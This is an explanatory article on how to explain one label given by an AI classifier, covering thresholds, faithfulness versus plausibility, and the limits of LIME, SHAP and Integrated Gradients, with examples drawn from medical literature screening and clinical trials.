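# Explaining why a production AI system gave one item its label: methods, reliability and limits

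## What it means to explain one classification

A classifier is a system that assigns an item one label from a fixed set. The item may be an email, a scan, an interview transcript or the abstract of a medical paper. The set may have as few as two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "include" and "exclude". Explaining one classification means saying why the classifier gave a particular item its label. Co-authors, journal reviewers and ethics boards ask researchers who label their material with AI systems for such explanations, and regulators ask the providers of those systems.

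Computer scientists study these accounts under the names explainability and interpretability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the field has no consensus on what constitutes an explanation, and they ask anyone who proposes a method to specify what it explains and to whom. Even a single label on one item comes out of several parts of the system, and an account may concern any of them.

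### Score, threshold and label

Many classifiers compute a number for each item, called its score, and then use a rule to convert the score into a label. The rule is often a threshold, so items that score at or above it get one label and the rest get the other.

Cochrane produces systematic reviews, which gather the research on a medical question. Most of its reviews admit only randomised controlled trials (RCTs), experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance. Finding those trials means sorting through far more records of other kinds. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) documents in detail the Cochrane RCT Classifier, which does the initial screening. The classifier turns each title and abstract into a string of ones and zeros that shows which words and short phrases occur in them. Two statistical models,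 trained on 280,620 records that volunteers had already labelled, convert the string into a raw number between about −1 and +8. A final formula rescales that number into a score between 0 and 1, which approximates the probability that the record reports a randomised trial.

Cochrane's advisers wanted the classifier to catch at least 99% of trials, so the developers scored 49,025 records whose status they knew and set the threshold at the score that achieved this. About 8% of the records the classifier kept at that threshold reported a trial. Someone who asks why the classifier kept a given record may therefore need to hear about the 99% target more than about the wording of the abstract, because a stricter threshold could have excluded the same record with the same score.

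Other classifiers, such as those compared in *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type*, compute a probability for each label, such as "drug" and "non-drug", and assign the label with the higher probability. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can output the label as a word. Even then, a rule outside the model may determine the final label. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, the language model GPT-4o could mark an abstract "maybe" when there was too little information to exclude it, and the reviewers counted both "yes" and "maybe" as inclusions.

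### One item or all of them, from inside or outside

An explanation can cover one item or the classifier's behaviour as a whole. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) treats a classifier as a function that maps items to labels, and an explanation system as a second function that maps each item to some property of it. The paper illustrates the difference in scope with a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. A tree small enough to read in full is a global explanation, because it accounts for every label it could give. A large tree is too much to take in, but the questions along a single path still make a local explanation, an account of why one item got its label. Language models have no known form that people can read in either way, so someone has to construct the explanation after the model exists.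 This is called post-hoc explanation.

How much someone explaining a classification can see depends on who runs the model. Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read outputs, but not see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or internal activity. Researchers who rent a commercial model usually have little more than this, and sometimes they don't even get the score. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial language models but left the probabilities behind the labels out of its analysis because the vendors' interfaces did not consistently supply comparable ones.

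### The system around the model

Researchers already use such systems for a good deal of their reading. Thomas and colleagues report that Cochrane's classifier spared volunteers from checking 185,039 of 449,480 records in 2018. For the review *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet excluded papers with clearly unrelated titles and sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance, and a person then checked the upper levels. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 judged full papers in orthopaedics by the same criteria as two human reviewers. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who study explainability, had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers in their field. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

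In each of these cases the model is one part of a production system, an AI system run as a service for customers. The system also includes instructions to the model, filters before and after it, and the provider's updates over time, and any of these can decide a label. In *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*, Moberg and Gornitzki (2025) tested Cochrane's classifier inside Covidence, a software product for systematic reviews, where it tags records "Possible RCT" or "Not RCT". Covidence passes a record to the classifier only if the title has at least 15 characters and the abstract at least 400. Shorter records go straight to human screening, so their character count explains how they are handled. Moberg and Gornitzki also found that one export file format put stray special characters into some abstracts, after which the classifier missed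 slightly more trials.

With a language model, other items in the same request and earlier chats may also affect a label, and an account that mentions only the abstract and the model leaves these out. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* sent titles to the model 25 at a time, so each title was labelled alongside 24 others. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* repeated its tests in separate sessions, in case traces of earlier chats were affecting later answers.

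### Four questions in one

"Why did this item get this label?" can ask for four different things:

- dependence: which parts of the input did the label depend on?
- change: what alteration to the input would have produced a different label?
- computation: what did the model do internally to get from the input to the label?
- correctness: is the label right?

People easily confuse them, especially by inferring dependence from correctness. A system can label a trial correctly without relying on the evidence in the abstract. Windisch and colleagues tested this on 250 published cancer trials, asking GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 to label each trial positive or negative according to whether it had met its main goal. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time with the title and abstract, 79% to 88% with the title alone, and 63% to 67% with only the DOI, the string of characters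 that identifies a paper online. Always answering "positive" would have scored 58.4%. The DOI result is weak, since for two of the three models the margin of error includes that baseline. The title result is stronger evidence that a model can often get the label right without seeing the results section.

The same experiment also shows how to test directly whether a label depends on the text. Windisch and colleagues rewrote the sentences reporting each trial's main outcome to turn success into failure and vice versa, changing as little else as they could. The models' labels matched the rewritten outcome in 96% to 99% of cases, so these models mostly follow the abstract when it is present. This result covers 250 trials taken together, and someone would still have to run the edited version of any single trial to learn whether its label depends on the reported outcome.

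Knowing exactly what a label depended on does not make the label right. In the 2024 supplement to its handbook, Cochrane prints a search filter for finding trials in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. The filter retrieves a record if its abstract contains "randomized", "placebo", "randomly", "trial" or "groups", or if the record carries one of a few index terms, and then drops studies of animals alone. Anyone can see which term caused a retrieval. Yet when Glanville, Kotas and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier revision in *Which are the most sensitive search filters to identify randomized controlled trials*, only 14% of the records it retrieved belonged to their reference collection of trials. Some real trials may have been missing from that collection, but hardly enough to account for the other 86%. The filter is designed to miss very few trials, and it caught 96% of the known ones.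 But if retrieving a record meant labelling it a trial, most of the labels would be wrong.

How a system computed a label is a separate question from what the label depends on and what would change it. Suppose one rule includes an abstract if it contains either of two words, and another checks whether both words are absent and includes the abstract if they are not. The rules follow different steps but give the same label to every possible abstract, so no test that alters the input can distinguish them. Even perfect answers to the other two questions would therefore not reveal the computation. Conversely, a person could have a complete record of the arithmetic inside a language model and still not know which sentence to edit to change the label.

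An explanation can be true but contain too little information for its purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the example of a heat map on a mammogram, which colours the regions that a model's output depended on. The heat map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found, but give her no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

### Two models and one abstract

A small invented example shows how the questions differ. A screening system marks an abstract "include", and the abstract contains both "randomised" and "placebo". The system could be using either of two models. The either-word model includes an abstract if at least one of the words appears, while the both-words model includes it only if both appear.

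| The abstract contains | Either-word model | Both-words model |
|---|---|---|
| "randomised" and "placebo" | include | include |
| "randomised" only | include | exclude |
| "placebo" only | include | exclude |
| neither word | exclude | exclude |

The either-word model is Cochrane's search filter cut down to two terms. Requiring every condition to hold is just as ordinary. For example, a demonstration search in the same supplement requires each record to have a term for breast cancer, a term for the drug tamoxifen and a term for a trial.

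Both models give this abstract the same label, so the label alone is not enough to tell which model produced it. They give different labels when one of the two words is removed. If "placebo" is deleted, for example, the both-words model switches to "exclude" and the either-word model keeps its original label. A researcher who can resubmit an edited abstract can therefore identify the model with one query, but this is impossible if she has only the original label, perhaps from a service that has since changed.

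Even someone who knows how the model works has to decide what it means for a label to "depend" on a word. Under the both-words model, the label clearly depends on "placebo", because removing that word changes the label. Under the either-word model, removing "placebo" or "randomised" alone changes nothing, but removing both flips the label. It would be odd to conclude that neither word mattered, even though the model didn't need both. Methods that score each word's contribution have to settle how to treat such cases, and some assign the same scores under both models.

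### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the both-words model correctly includes a paper, and the system explains the decision by saying "the abstract reports a randomised trial". That sentence is true of the abstract, and any reviewer would accept it as a reason to include the paper. But it is false as an account of the model, because this model rejects randomised trials whose abstracts never mention a placebo, such as a comparison of two operations. A reviewer who believed the explanation would have no reason to look for the missing surgical trials.

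The standard terms for what has gone wrong come from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. A faithful explanation of a single label matches what the output depended on. The sentence about the randomised trial is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of how it got there. That account is more useful to someone looking for errors than a convincing but false one. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason for it, might take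 that reason to be the model's.

Nobody can therefore judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. They also rule out checking explanations against the correct labels, because a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and correct labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

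An explanation can also be useful without showing what the model used. In their hypothetical example, a heat map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the particular words and marks are chosen at random.

Many practitioners do not yet follow this argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had evaluated the explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample was small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough.

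If human judgement is out, something else has to stand in for it. Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measurable properties and explain them with a classifier that names the landscape in a photograph. Suppose it labels a picture "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency asks whether other pictures with that same explanation also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency asks for more: any picture that contains a zebra should get the label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree. Both are matters of degree. The sufficiency of an explanation for item *x* is the probability that another item *x′*, drawn at random from those to which the explanation applies, gets the same label:

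$$m^{s}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,\text{the explanation of } x \text{ also holds for } x'\big)$$

In the screening example, suppose the explanation is "contains 'placebo'", and 200 abstracts in a collection contain that word, 170 of them with "randomised" as well. The either-word model labels all 200 "include", so the sufficiency is 1. The both-words model gives that label to only the 170, so the sufficiency is 0.85. If the both-words model is then used on a collection of psychology papers about the placebo effect, where only 40 of the 200 abstracts also contain "randomised", the sufficiency falls to 0.2, although the model, the abstract and the explanation have not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude more generally that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each new setting.

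Their measure can also give a perfect score to a misleading explanation. Every abstract that contains both words gets "include" from either model, so the explanation "contains both words" scores 1 for both models. For the either-word model, this explanation wrongly suggests that both words were needed, and only a test that deletes a word reveals the error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes the same difficulty across the field. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they use substitute tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

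Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so loses something, which means that anyone who looks hard enough will find an input where the two diverge. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose instead to assess the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, down to a single item.

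## Feature attribution: how the scores are computed and what they imply

Feature attribution is one of the most widely used kinds of local explanation. It gives each feature of an item, such as a word in an abstract or a column in a table, a number for its contribution to the classifier's output. That output is usually the score, because the label changes only when the score crosses the threshold. Users generally take a positive number to mean that the feature raised the output, a negative number to mean that it lowered it, and zero to mean that it had no influence.

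LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, three of the best-known methods, all compare the item with either altered copies of itself or a baseline (a reference input or set of inputs). The user has to choose the comparison, and this choice makes a large difference even for the two small screening models, the either-word model and the both-words model.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016. It replaces the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one item, with a model simple enough to read. The procedure has four steps:

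1. Make many altered copies of the item, for example by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, to the weighted scores. The coefficients are the attributions.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write a simplified version of the fit as

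$$\beta^{*}=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\langle\beta,x'\rangle-f(x')\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here *f* is the classifier's score, *x′* is an altered copy and β is the list of coefficients. The copies come from a distribution μ that produces more copies near the item than far from it, so it replaces the weights. The last term keeps the coefficients small, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

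The screening example has only four possible inputs, so the fit is easy to do by hand. The output is 1 for "include" and 0 for "exclude", the linear model has a constant, and the fit omits the λ term. If all four versions of the abstract count equally, each word gets a coefficient of 1/2 under both models. If instead the original abstract has weight 1, each version with one word deleted has weight 1/2, and the version with neither word has weight 1/4, each word gets 1/3 under the either-word model and 2/3 under the both-words model. LIME's coefficients now differ between the two models solely because of a change in how quickly the weight falls with distance.

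LIME needs only black-box access. It also works on a service that returns only labels, as in this example, but then it can't detect score changes too small to change the label. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different attributions. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) lists this noise and the computation needed to score all the copies among the method's drawbacks.

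### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Imagine adding the features to an empty item one at a time and noting how much the score changes as each one arrives. The change depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over every possible order of arrival:

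$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any set of features without feature *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

Take the abstract that contains both "randomised" and "placebo", with an abstract that contains neither word as the baseline. Two words can arrive in only two orders, so the formula for "placebo" is

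$$\phi_{\text{placebo}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{placebo only})-v(\text{neither})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{randomised only})\big]$$

The Shapley value of "placebo" is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ under the either-word model and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ under the both-words model. The calculation for "randomised" is the same, so both words get ½ under both models. Yet deleting "placebo" from an abstract that has both words flips the label only under the both-words model, so a deletion test gives 0 for the either-word model and 1 for the both-words model. The Shapley value averages that change with the effect of adding "placebo" to an abstract that has neither word, which is 1 for the either-word model and 0 for the both-words model, so the average is ½ for each.

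Deleting a word is an obvious way to make it absent, but a patient's age or blood pressure cannot simply be missing from a model that expects a number. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the two usual definitions. Interventional SHAP fills in each absent feature with values from the baseline data, whatever the values of the features that remain, and averages the resulting scores. Observational SHAP uses only fill-in values that occur together with the features that remain:

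$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

In these formulas, *x*<sub>*S*</sub> is the item's values on the features in *S*, and *X* is a random record from the baseline data.

The definitions can differ on which features a model uses. Suppose half the abstracts in a collection contain both "randomised" and "placebo" and the other half contain neither. Suppose also that a model checks only for "randomised" and includes every abstract that contains it. For an abstract with both words, interventional SHAP gives "randomised" 1/2 and "placebo" 0. Observational SHAP gives each word 1/4, even though the model ignores "placebo", because every abstract in the collection that contains "placebo" also contains "randomised".

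Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake, but it has to score abstracts that contain one word without the other, and the collection has none. The explanation of a real abstract therefore depends partly on how the model handles artificial ones. Günther and colleagues construct a case in which someone could alter a model's SHAP values without changing its output on any real item, by changing how it behaves on inputs that never occur. The standard software mostly computes the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate.

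The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the empty baseline in the screening example is replaced with an abstract that contains "randomised" but not "placebo", then "placebo" gets 1 and "randomised" gets 0 under the both-words model, while both words get 0 under the either-word model. The attributions now distinguish the two models, but "randomised" gets 0 under the both-words model even though deleting it would flip the label.

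*Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT) treatment recommendation and outcome prediction* describes models that predict which operation a clinic would prescribe for a patient with walking difficulties. In one example, the average probability of a certain thigh-muscle operation is 15%. The patient's range of knee movement contributes −11 percentage points and age contributes +6, which brings the prediction to 10%. According to the paper, these values depend on local practice and will vary between clinics. The −11 points therefore describe the patient's knee in comparison with the other patients in the data.

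### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, that shows how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. The user picks a baseline input *x̄*, such as an all-black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the item, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

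$$\text{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

Applying Integrated Gradients to the screening models requires defining scores for inputs between "absent" and "present". Let *a* and *b* represent the two words, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, the product *ab* matches the output of the both-words model, and *a* + *b* − *ab* matches that of the either-word model. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α. The slope for each variable is α under the both-words formula and 1 − α under the either-word formula, and both slopes average 1/2 along the line. So Integrated Gradients, like SHAP with an empty baseline, gives each word 1/2 under both models.

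At the abstract, where *a* = *b* = 1, the slope is 1 under the both-words formula and 0 under the either-word formula. These slopes match the deletion test, so the plain gradient keeps information that averaging along the path removes. But the match depends on the choice of formulas, since others with the same values at the four corners could have different slopes at the abstract.

The costs in the following table use the settings that Bilodeau and colleagues chose for their own tests on tabular data.

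| Method | Access needed | Cost for one item | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | scores for altered inputs | one run per copy (100 copies) | how to alter the item, how fast the weights fall, λ |
| SHAP | scores for altered inputs | exact calculation: all 2ⁿ sets of features; estimate: about 50,000 runs (500 samples of feature sets for each of 100 baseline records) | baseline data, meaning of "absent", number of samples |
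| Integrated Gradients | gradients, which normally require the model's weights | one gradient calculation per step (20 steps) | baseline input, number of steps |

Twenty features can be combined into more than a million sets, so exact SHAP is infeasible for the words of a whole abstract. Integrated Gradients takes much less computation, but a researcher who rents a model through a vendor's interface usually cannot compute it.

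### What the theorem rules out

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties that their users often regard as a guarantee of quality. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the item's score and the average score over the baseline μ:

$$\sum_{j}\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The walking-clinic example is complete in this sense, since −11 and +6 account for the whole difference between 15% and 10%. The other property is linearity. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would have if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP always has both properties. Integrated Gradients is always linear, and it is complete if the model is smooth enough, though the original paper's broader claim of completeness is false. LIME and plain gradients each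 lack at least one of the two properties.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a method satisfying both completeness and linearity cannot reliably show how the score would change if one feature of the item changed somewhat, which is what many users want to know. They call this the model's counterfactual behaviour. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk of default, and someone checking an X-ray classifier might ask whether its output responds to a watermark.

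The theorem has three assumptions:

- The features are continuous, and there is room on either side of the item's value for the change in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would also work for features with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in which the change takes place. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside is enough.
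- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in the specified way near the item and consist of linear pieces elsewhere, which moderately large neural networks can do.

The proof treats the user as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attributions and nothing else, and then decides whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is measured on the model for which the user's rule does worst. The theorem is that, for every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

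$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis at random with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These values exactly meet the limit in the formula, so no rule based on the attributions can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

A model with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a screening score depends only on the average age of a trial's patients. The item is a trial with an average age of 50, the baseline is a single trial with an average age of 70, and a researcher wants to know whether the score would rise or fall if the patients were slightly older. With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 50 minus the score at 70. Suppose two models both give 0.6 at 50 and 0.4 at 70, but the score falls steadily with age in the first, while in the second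 it rises between 45 and 55 and then falls. Both get an attribution of 0.2, although their scores move in opposite directions around age 50.

The general proof constructs such pairs by fixing any desired behaviour inside the neighbourhood, extending the model as a straight line outside it, and choosing the line's slope so that the average over the baseline produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends the construction to many features, because the model can be a sum of one-feature functions. When two models with opposite behaviour have the same attributions, a decision rule that uses only the attributions must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability *t* for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − *t* and its sensitivity at most *t*.

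A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the score would stay the same if the feature changed. Researchers do make the second inference. For example, *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning* treats a SHAP value of zero as meaning that the feature contributed nothing to that patient's prediction.

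The two-word example illustrates the same problem, but it is not an instance of the theorem. A word is either in the abstract or not, so there is no continuous range around the item's value, and the example uses two fixed rules rather than a rich class of models. The theorem applies only to users who have only the attributions. Someone who can query the model again may be able to test the change directly.

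SHAP uses a stated formula to divide the difference between the item's score and the baseline's among the item's features, and it does this correctly. A defender could add that it was never meant to forecast the effect of a change. That does not help the loan applicant, though, and Bilodeau and colleagues direct their criticism at people who use attributions to advise applicants or look for watermarks.

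### Worst cases and typical models

Another objection is that the theorem measures a decision rule only on the models for which the rule does worst, and these might be contrived functions that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their proof yields infinitely many counterexamples for any pair of behaviours, but this alone does not answer the objection, since an infinite set of models can still be very rare in practice.

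They also calculate an average over a simple family of models with one feature, *f*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *n* is fixed at 2 or more and *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. This family is too small for the theorem to cover. They conclude that the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there for at least a quarter of the models. For example, if *n* = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36*a* − 1, which is positive only when *a* is above about 2.8. The slope is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 0.5. The signs disagree when *a* is between these two values, which is the case for about 31% of the models.

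However, the result is narrower than stated in the paper. The proof omits the baseline's mean, which is correct only if that mean is zero, but the proposition does not include that condition. If the baseline is always 0.8, the stated conditions still hold, but the attribution becomes 0.36*a* − 0.2 and the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. So the average-case calculation shows that, for a very simple family of models, errors can be common with some baselines and rare with others.

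The paper's experiments are better evidence about the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* bacteria, and the age of abalone (a sea snail). Three were image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification datasets; on the abalone dataset, the networks predicted a number instead of a class.

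For each network they took 20 test items and computed attributions for every numerical feature, or for ten sampled pixels in the case of images. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each item with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. They then put two questions to the attributions:

- Would increasing the feature give a higher output than decreasing it? The test used the sign and size of the attribution.
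- Is the output unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varies more than in 80% of comparable cases? The test used only the size.

They tried 40 cut-offs for each test and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros (each feature's average after rescaling) than with a baseline of each feature's minimum, though both were often close to guessing. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over nearby points) did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but no better in many other cases. On images, every method was close to guessing.

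Much of the worst-case objection does not apply to these results, because nobody designed the networks to defeat the methods. Shifts of 1% to 50% of a feature's range gave similar results to shifts of 10%. But the size of the differences is hard to judge, because the paper presents its findings as plots without a summary score for each method. The networks were also small by the standards of 2022, and none was a language model. Other researchers have since tested attribution methods in other ways and on larger models.

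### A clinical trial and a value of zero

Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of a risky reading. Clinical trials admit only patients who meet eligibility criteria, such as limits on laboratory values, and strict criteria make it harder to find enough patients. In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Liu and colleagues used health records to work out which criteria lung-cancer trials could drop. The model's features were the criteria, and its output was a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate under the treatment with that in the control group. A lower ratio favours the treatment. Liu and colleagues concluded that Shapley values near zero "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio".

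*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, which summarises the study, reports that some common criteria, such as laboratory results, barely affected the outcome. Relaxing the criteria with this method doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the relative risk by 0.05.

An invented example shows how a criterion can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the hazard ratio. Suppose a trial has two criteria, and the hazard ratio is 0.7 when both or neither apply, but 0.9 when only one does. Adding a criterion to an empty list raises the ratio by 0.2, and adding it to a list that already has the other one lowers the ratio by 0.2. Each criterion's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Yet dropping one criterion from the full list would raise the hazard ratio from 0.7 to 0.9.

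Bilodeau and colleagues go further and apply their theorem to the study, concluding that such inferences are not guaranteed to be more reliable than guessing. This stretches the theorem somewhat, because the proof needs continuous features, or at least features with more than a few values, whereas a criterion either applies or does not. The invented calculation shows that a Shapley value of zero can mislead in this setting, but it is no evidence that one misled Liu and colleagues. That depends on whether the effects of their criteria cancelled out across combinations, which cannot be determined from the Shapley values alone.

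A later paper, *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, applied a revised version of the method to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A Shapley value near zero again suggests that a criterion has no significant effect, but the researchers added several safeguards. They recalculated every value on 1,000 random resamples of the patients, and considered dropping a criterion only if it excluded at least 5% of the patients. Resampling shows how much a value varies with the choice of patients, but it does not detect opposite effects that cancel out, because they would cancel in every resample too.

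In the same study, the researchers also ran a more direct check by removing the criteria that the method had selected and recalculating the hazard ratio. In one of their two databases, the ratio fell for eight of the nine trials and stayed the same for the ninth, where the method had removed nothing. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers used the same records to choose the criteria and to check the result. Even so, the new hazard ratio measures the effect of dropping those criteria, which a Shapley value does not.

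### Where attribution works

Attribution is reliable when the model is linear, because each feature has a fixed weight and a change in the feature has the same effect wherever it starts. The gradient is the list of weights, and LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both multiply the weight by the difference between the item's value and the baseline's. A user who knows that difference can recover the weight, unless the two values are equal, in which case the attribution is zero whatever the weight.

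SHAP also gives a clear answer for additive models, which are sums of separate functions that may be curved. If *g*ⱼ is the function for feature *j*, the interventional SHAP value is

$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X_j)\big]$$

The attribution is the feature's own contribution to the score, minus its average contribution. It is correct for the item's current value of the feature, but if the function could have any shape, the user cannot tell what would happen to the score at a slightly different value.

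Günther and colleagues make this limitation precise. They take all the models of a given kind that produce the observed output for the item, then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the original group. This ability is a standard measure of a group's complexity. By this definition, SHAP is informative about decision trees if the user knows a limit on their depth and the measure uses enough data points. It is uninformative about trees of unlimited depth and about additive models built from such trees.

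An item's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the item. In a sufficiently deep tree, the outputs for those inputs can be set to produce any required SHAP values, whatever the tree outputs for all other inputs. Judging SHAP values by what they tell a user about the whole model is a demanding standard, since the user may only want to know about one item. But a user who asks what would change that item's label is also asking how the model treats other inputs.

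For very small changes to a continuous feature, plain gradients work where complete and linear methods can fail. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can tell a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error if the change is small enough. Potyka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a property they call local faithfulness. An attribution method is locally faithful if, near the item, raising a feature with a positive attribution always raises the score and raising a feature with a negative attribution always lowers it. They show that any such method must essentially agree with the gradient about the sign, and they recommend gradients for differentiable models with continuous data.

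How small the change has to be depends on the model. Potyka and colleagues use a detector that gives higher scores to values further from zero:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x^2}}$$

At *x* = −0.5 the score is about 0.56 and the gradient is negative, so a small increase in *x* lowers the score. Increasing *x* to 0 lowers the score to 0.5, but increasing it to 1 raises the score to about 0.73. No single number for the feature can correctly describe both changes. At *x* = 0 the gradient is zero, although moving *x* in either direction raises the score.

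The gradient alone does not show where such a turn will come. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have any slope at one point and behave quite differently very close by. Gradients become informative if the user knows that slopes are limited in size and cannot change too quickly. A provider could also publish, along with the gradient, a radius within which it changes no faster than a stated rate, which is enough if slopes are also limited in size.

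These guarantees for small changes don't carry over directly to the words of an abstract. A blood-pressure reading can rise by a tenth of a unit, but a word can only be deleted whole, so the input changes in jumps. Potyka and colleagues attribute much of the noise in gradient explanations of text and images to such jumps, and suggest LIME as the natural extension of the gradient to this kind of data.

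## How feature attributions perform when tested

The most direct test of an attribution method is to compare its scores with a list of what the model used. A linear model's weights provide that list. For most other models nobody has such a list, so researchers use substitute tests. Each test checks one property that a faithful explanation should have, and a method can pass some tests and fail others.

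### Why there is rarely an answer key

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that some evaluations compare attributions with the true importance of each feature to the model. But that importance is usually unknown for complex models, which are the ones people mostly want explained.

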